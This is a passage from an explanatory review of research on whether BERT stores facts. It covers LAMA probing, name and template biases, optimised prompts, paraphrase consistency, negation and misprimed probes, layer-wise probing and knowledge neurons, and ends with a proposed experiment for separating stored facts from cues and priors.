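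BERT-large beats the baseline by 10 points overall, but by only 2 where several answers are right. The other 22 points may include facts that BERT knows and whose answers happen to be common. LAMA's scores alone can't separate these from guesses.

### Names that give away the answer

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed in *E-BERT* that BERT often gave answers that fit a person's name. For example, it predicted that the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, was Italian.

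To measure the effect, they removed two kinds of question from LAMA. The first filter deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]". These made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter applied to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. For each part of the person's name, it gave BERT a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]", and it deleted the original question if the right answer was among BERT's top three choices.

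BERT-base scored 29.2% before filtering, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both, so it kept about 69% of its original score. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%, keeping about 75%.

A second model's scores suggest that the questions left after filtering were not simply harder. Poerner and colleagues replaced the word pieces of each subject's name with a single vector for that person or thing, derived from Wikipedia. BERT-base with these vectors scored 29.1% before filtering and 28.2% afterwards. The filters may still remove questions about facts that BERT has stored. For example, the second filter would remove the question about Marais's native language even if BERT had stored the answer.

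### Templates that favour common answers

A template can also favour certain answers regardless of the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as T-REx but in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. On average, a relation's five most common answers cover 48% of its questions in LAMA, compared with 8% in WIKI-UNI.

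BERT-large's answers hardly adapted to this change. It gave one of its five most frequent answers to 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell by nearly half, from 30.4% to 16.5%.

Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", so that BERT's only input was the template. In more than half of the relations, the resulting probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's predictions for the full sentences. They describe this as guided guessing, in which the template supplies a distribution of likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence.

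The subject still has a substantial influence on BERT's answers. On WIKI-UNI, a model that always gave the same answer for a relation could score only 1.7% on average, so BERT needed information about the subject to reach 16.5%. That information could be a stored fact or a clue in the subject's name. WIKI-UNI also contains different facts from LAMA, so BERT's score may have dropped partly because it knows less about the subjects in WIKI-UNI.

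A poor template can also hide knowledge. The LAMA template for citizenship is "[X] is [MASK] citizen", and the expected answer is a country's name. For one Norwegian, BERT-base predicted "Danish", which fits the grammar better than "Norway". BERT-large scored 0% on this relation.

### Prompts that learn the answers

Later researchers searched for better templates, or prompts, using extra facts as training data. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of the template with vectors that need not match any real word. BERT's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only these vectors to minimise

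L_r = −(1 / |D_r|) Σ log P([MASK] = o | t_r(s))

Here D_r is the set of training facts for relation *r*, *s* and *o* are a fact's subject and object, and t_r(s) is the prompt with the subject inserted. This method, OptiPrompt, raised BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1% to 48.6%.

Although none of the training facts appeared in LAMA, the improvement does not necessarily reveal knowledge that the original templates had missed, because prompts can learn patterns from the training facts. For instance, about 60% of the answers about native languages are "French", and organisations with "football" in their name usually belong to FIFA. A simple classifier trained on these facts, using only the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6% on LAMA. OptiPrompt also found prompts that produced some correct answers from a network with BERT's architecture and random weights, which cannot contain any facts.

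Zhong and colleagues therefore divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models could predict it from the training facts, and hard otherwise. The three models were the simple classifier and two copies of BERT that started with some or all of their weights randomised.

| Prompts for BERT-base | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LAMA templates | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
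| AutoPrompt (searches for real tokens) | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's improvement came almost entirely from easy facts. Its prompt for the position someone held produced "bishop" for every such question in LAMA. OptiPrompt gained 34 points on easy facts and 9 on hard ones, so it may have brought out some knowledge that the original templates missed. Its score on hard facts is 68% of its overall score, compared with 78% for the original templates.

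Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that even a hard fact may be predictable from some pattern that the three models failed to learn, and that their analysis cannot identify which strategy produced a particular answer. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey, also says it is unclear whether optimised prompts add knowledge of their own. It recommends taking both the pretraining text and the distribution of answers into account.

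### Answers that change with the wording

If BERT retrieved a stored fact, it should give the same answer however someone phrased the question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. For a relation with *n* templates,

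consistency = (pairs of templates with the same answer) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

averaged over the facts. Suppose three of four templates produce "Paris" and the fourth "London". Three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%.

BERT had to choose only among the possible answers to each relation, which made the task easier than LAMA. With the original templates, BERT-large answered 48.1% of the facts correctly, and its consistency was 61.1%. It answered only 29.5% of the facts correctly with every template. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.1%.

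In one example, BERT-large correctly predicted Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw. But it predicted Madagascar when the prompt used "is native to" and Luxembourg when the prompt used "is a [MASK]-born person".

Consistency alone isn't evidence of stored facts, since a model that always gave the most common answer would be perfectly consistent. Inconsistent answers don't rule out stored facts either. BERT-large gave the right answer with at least one template for 65.7% of facts, although some of these answers may have been right by chance.

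Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base to give the same answer to paraphrased prompts about three relations. On 25 relations not covered by this training, the share of facts it got right with every phrasing rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. So BERT had probably already stored some of these facts but could not retrieve them reliably.

### Negation and misleading words

Adding "not" to a sentence should usually change the answer. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested this with 72 sentences from a psychology experiment, such as "A robin is a [MASK]" and "A robin is not a [MASK]". It compared the probabilities BERT gave to a word that names the right category ("bird") and one that doesn't ("tree"). BERT linked nouns to their categories well, but it failed to change which word it favored when the sentence contained "not".

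*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) added negations to LAMA. BERT-large completed both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly". Negation left its first choice unchanged for 23% of one-to-one facts, 45% of facts where many subjects share an answer, and 54% of facts with several right answers. Its answers therefore changed more often than the "fly" example suggests, though the new answers were not necessarily correct.

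This is weak evidence against stored facts, because BERT could have stored the fact that birds fly and still fail to apply "not". But the failure suggests that BERT often relies on an association between the subject and the answer without using the rest of the sentence.

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze tested whether one misleading word could override an answer that BERT-large had originally got right. In "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of [MASK]", BERT's first choice changed from Moscow to Kiev. They used misleading words of increasing plausibility. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

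| Type of question | Random object | Right answer for another subject | BERT's own plausible wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 87.3 | 79.4 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| Many subjects share an answer | 77.9 | 51.7 | 40.1 | 58.8 |
| Several answers are right | 73.4 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| Place of birth (a separate set of 386) | 88.3 | 55.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT's answers come more from shallow pattern matching than from recalling facts. The results also fit another explanation, that BERT stores the fact too weakly to outweigh a word it can copy from the prompt. Copying would have been useful in pretraining because a masked word often occurs elsewhere in the same passage.

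Cao and colleagues found that copying can help BERT too. They placed a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph before each question. When the paragraph contained the answer, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1%. When it didn't, accuracy fell from 25.4% to 23.3%.

Giving BERT ten examples of other facts, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", raised accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%, mainly because BERT more often chose the right type of answer, such as a city. Among answers of the right type, the correct one fell in rank almost as often (31% of questions) as it rose (33%).

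### Facts that guessing cannot explain

The tests leave BERT with 40% to 78% of its original score on most groups of questions. Multiplying these shares together would not be valid, because each test uses a different starting score and several remove the same lucky guesses. A right answer that fails a test may still have come from a stored fact.

BERT's answers about capital cities provide the strongest evidence for such facts. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, BERT-base scored 68.0% on one-to-one relations, compared with 0.2% for a model that always gave the most common answer in the training data and 0.3% for the classifier that used words in names. BERT-large also gave consistent answers about capitals in 92% of paraphrase pairs, and misleading words affected its answers on one-to-one relations less than its other answers.

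BERT must therefore have stored something that links particular countries to particular cities, though it may not be the relation "capital of". Petroni and colleagues' warning still applies, because a country and its capital often occur together in text. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites a similar hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues, that BERT picks whichever candidate of the right type is most similar to the subject.

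### Where in the network the answers appear

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) tested whether BERT-base's earlier layers contain facts that the last layer has lost. They kept BERT frozen, trained a new output layer for each of its 12 layers, and then ran LAMA with each one.

Accuracy rose with depth, and most of the increase came after layer 8. For about 15% of the relations in T-REx, accuracy nearly doubled in the last layer. But the last layer missed 18% of the T-REx questions that at least one layer answered correctly, and about 33% of such questions in the other parts of LAMA. For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", the output layer for layer 10 predicted "Philadelphia", which ranked 26th at the last layer.

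Wallat and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that BERT loses before its output. The numbers probably overstate the loss, because counting a success at any of 12 layers gives BERT 12 chances to guess correctly. Each new output layer also has about 24 million trained parameters, so the objections to powerful probes apply here too. If layer 10 does encode the information about Philadelphia, that information still doesn't determine BERT's final answer.

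The researchers then applied the same method to fine-tuned copies of BERT. Up to layer 6, all of them contained about as much factual knowledge as the original, and the losses occurred in later layers. A copy fine-tuned to rank search results lost the least. Its last layer was worse than an earlier one on only 2% of the relations in T-REx, compared with 43% for a copy fine-tuned to answer questions and 7% for the original BERT.

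More fine-tuning data did not prevent forgetting. A copy of BERT that continued word prediction on about 8.8 million search passages retained no more facts than one trained on some 500 Wikipedia articles, and it retained substantially fewer on two of the four parts of LAMA. For copies fine-tuned on other tasks, part of the apparent loss may come from how it was measured. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can leave a fact in a form that an output layer for word prediction cannot easily read.

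### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce a factual answer and then changed them. They focused on the feed-forward blocks and treated each of the 3,072 numbers inside a block as the activation of one neuron. BERT-base has 12 of these blocks, which gives it 36,864 neurons.

Their method has three steps:

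1. **Score the neurons.** For a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is [MASK]", they apply integrated gradients to the neurons instead of the input words. A neuron's score estimates how much the probability of "Ottawa" rises as its activation goes from zero to its normal value.
2. **Filter across prompts.** They repeat this with differently worded prompts for the same fact and keep the neurons that score highly on most of them. This should remove neurons that respond only to the wording of one prompt.
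3. **Change the activations.** They suppress the remaining neurons by setting their activations to zero, or amplify them by doubling their activations, and measure the probability of the right answer again.

Suppressing the neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. These neurons therefore affect BERT's answers, which neither LAMA nor the output layers in *BERTnesia* could show. However, the method selects neurons because they raise the probability of the right answer, so the fall after suppression is partly a result of how they were selected.

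It is also unclear what the neurons represent. All the prompts for a fact have the same subject and answer, so the filter cannot remove neurons that respond to a clue in the subject's name or that make the word "Ottawa" more likely in general. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences, and that BERT might not be able to use the same knowledge for reasoning.

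Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to calling this knowledge. The thesis grew out of work by Geva and colleagues, who described feed-forward blocks as a memory in which some neurons detect a pattern and others adjust the probabilities of the next word. The patterns could be very shallow, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". Niu and colleagues argue that the same methods can also locate and edit grammatical behaviour, such as agreement between a determiner and its noun. If so, finding neurons that influence the prediction "Ottawa" doesn't establish that they store a fact about Canada, because they may instead implement a pattern that makes certain words likely after others.

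This objection is about what the neurons do, and the finding that changing them changes the answer still stands. Answering it requires checking which other predictions also change. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) does this for models that process both images and text. It measures how much suppressing neurons weakens the target knowledge and how much other knowledge remains. Suppressing neurons chosen by an earlier method barely affected other knowledge but also had less effect on the target. The paper interprets this as a sign that those neurons had no strong link to any specific knowledge. The study extends the method to a new kind of model, so it does not settle the dispute about BERT.

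### Separating a fact, a cue and a prior

BERT can reach "French" in three ways. It can rely on a prior that makes "French" likely after this template whatever the subject is. It can use a cue in the prompt, such as the name "Jean" or a nearby word that it can copy. Or it can use something it stored about Jean Marais himself. The same change should affect the answer differently depending on which of these BERT uses.

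| Change | If BERT used a prior | If BERT used the name as a cue | If BERT used a stored fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the subject's name | Same answer | Answer may change | Answer may change |
| Substitute someone with a similar name but a different native language | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes to that person's language |
| Suppress the neurons that hold this fact | Same answer | Same answer | Answer becomes less likely, but only for this person |

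The second change separates facts from both alternatives if the new person's language is neither common in the data nor suggested by the name. A right answer is then hard to explain without stored information about that person. In Ceccaldi's case, by contrast, BERT answered "Italian" although "French" was both the right answer and the most common one, so the name must have outweighed both.

BERT may also combine the three routes. For example, when the name already makes "French" likely, a weak stored fact could raise it from second place to first. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare probabilities as well as top predictions.

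Researchers also need the third change to find out whether BERT uses a particular store. They could start with people whose native language BERT gets right even though both the name and the prior favor another answer. For each person, they could find the supposed knowledge neurons with one set of paraphrases and suppress them while testing another set. If BERT uses those neurons to recall the fact, the probability of the right answer should fall for that person on the new paraphrases. It should stay about the same for other people with the same native language, and BERT's answers to other questions about that person should also change little. If suppressing the neurons made "French" less likely for every French speaker, the neurons would be supporting the word "French" and not a fact about one actor.
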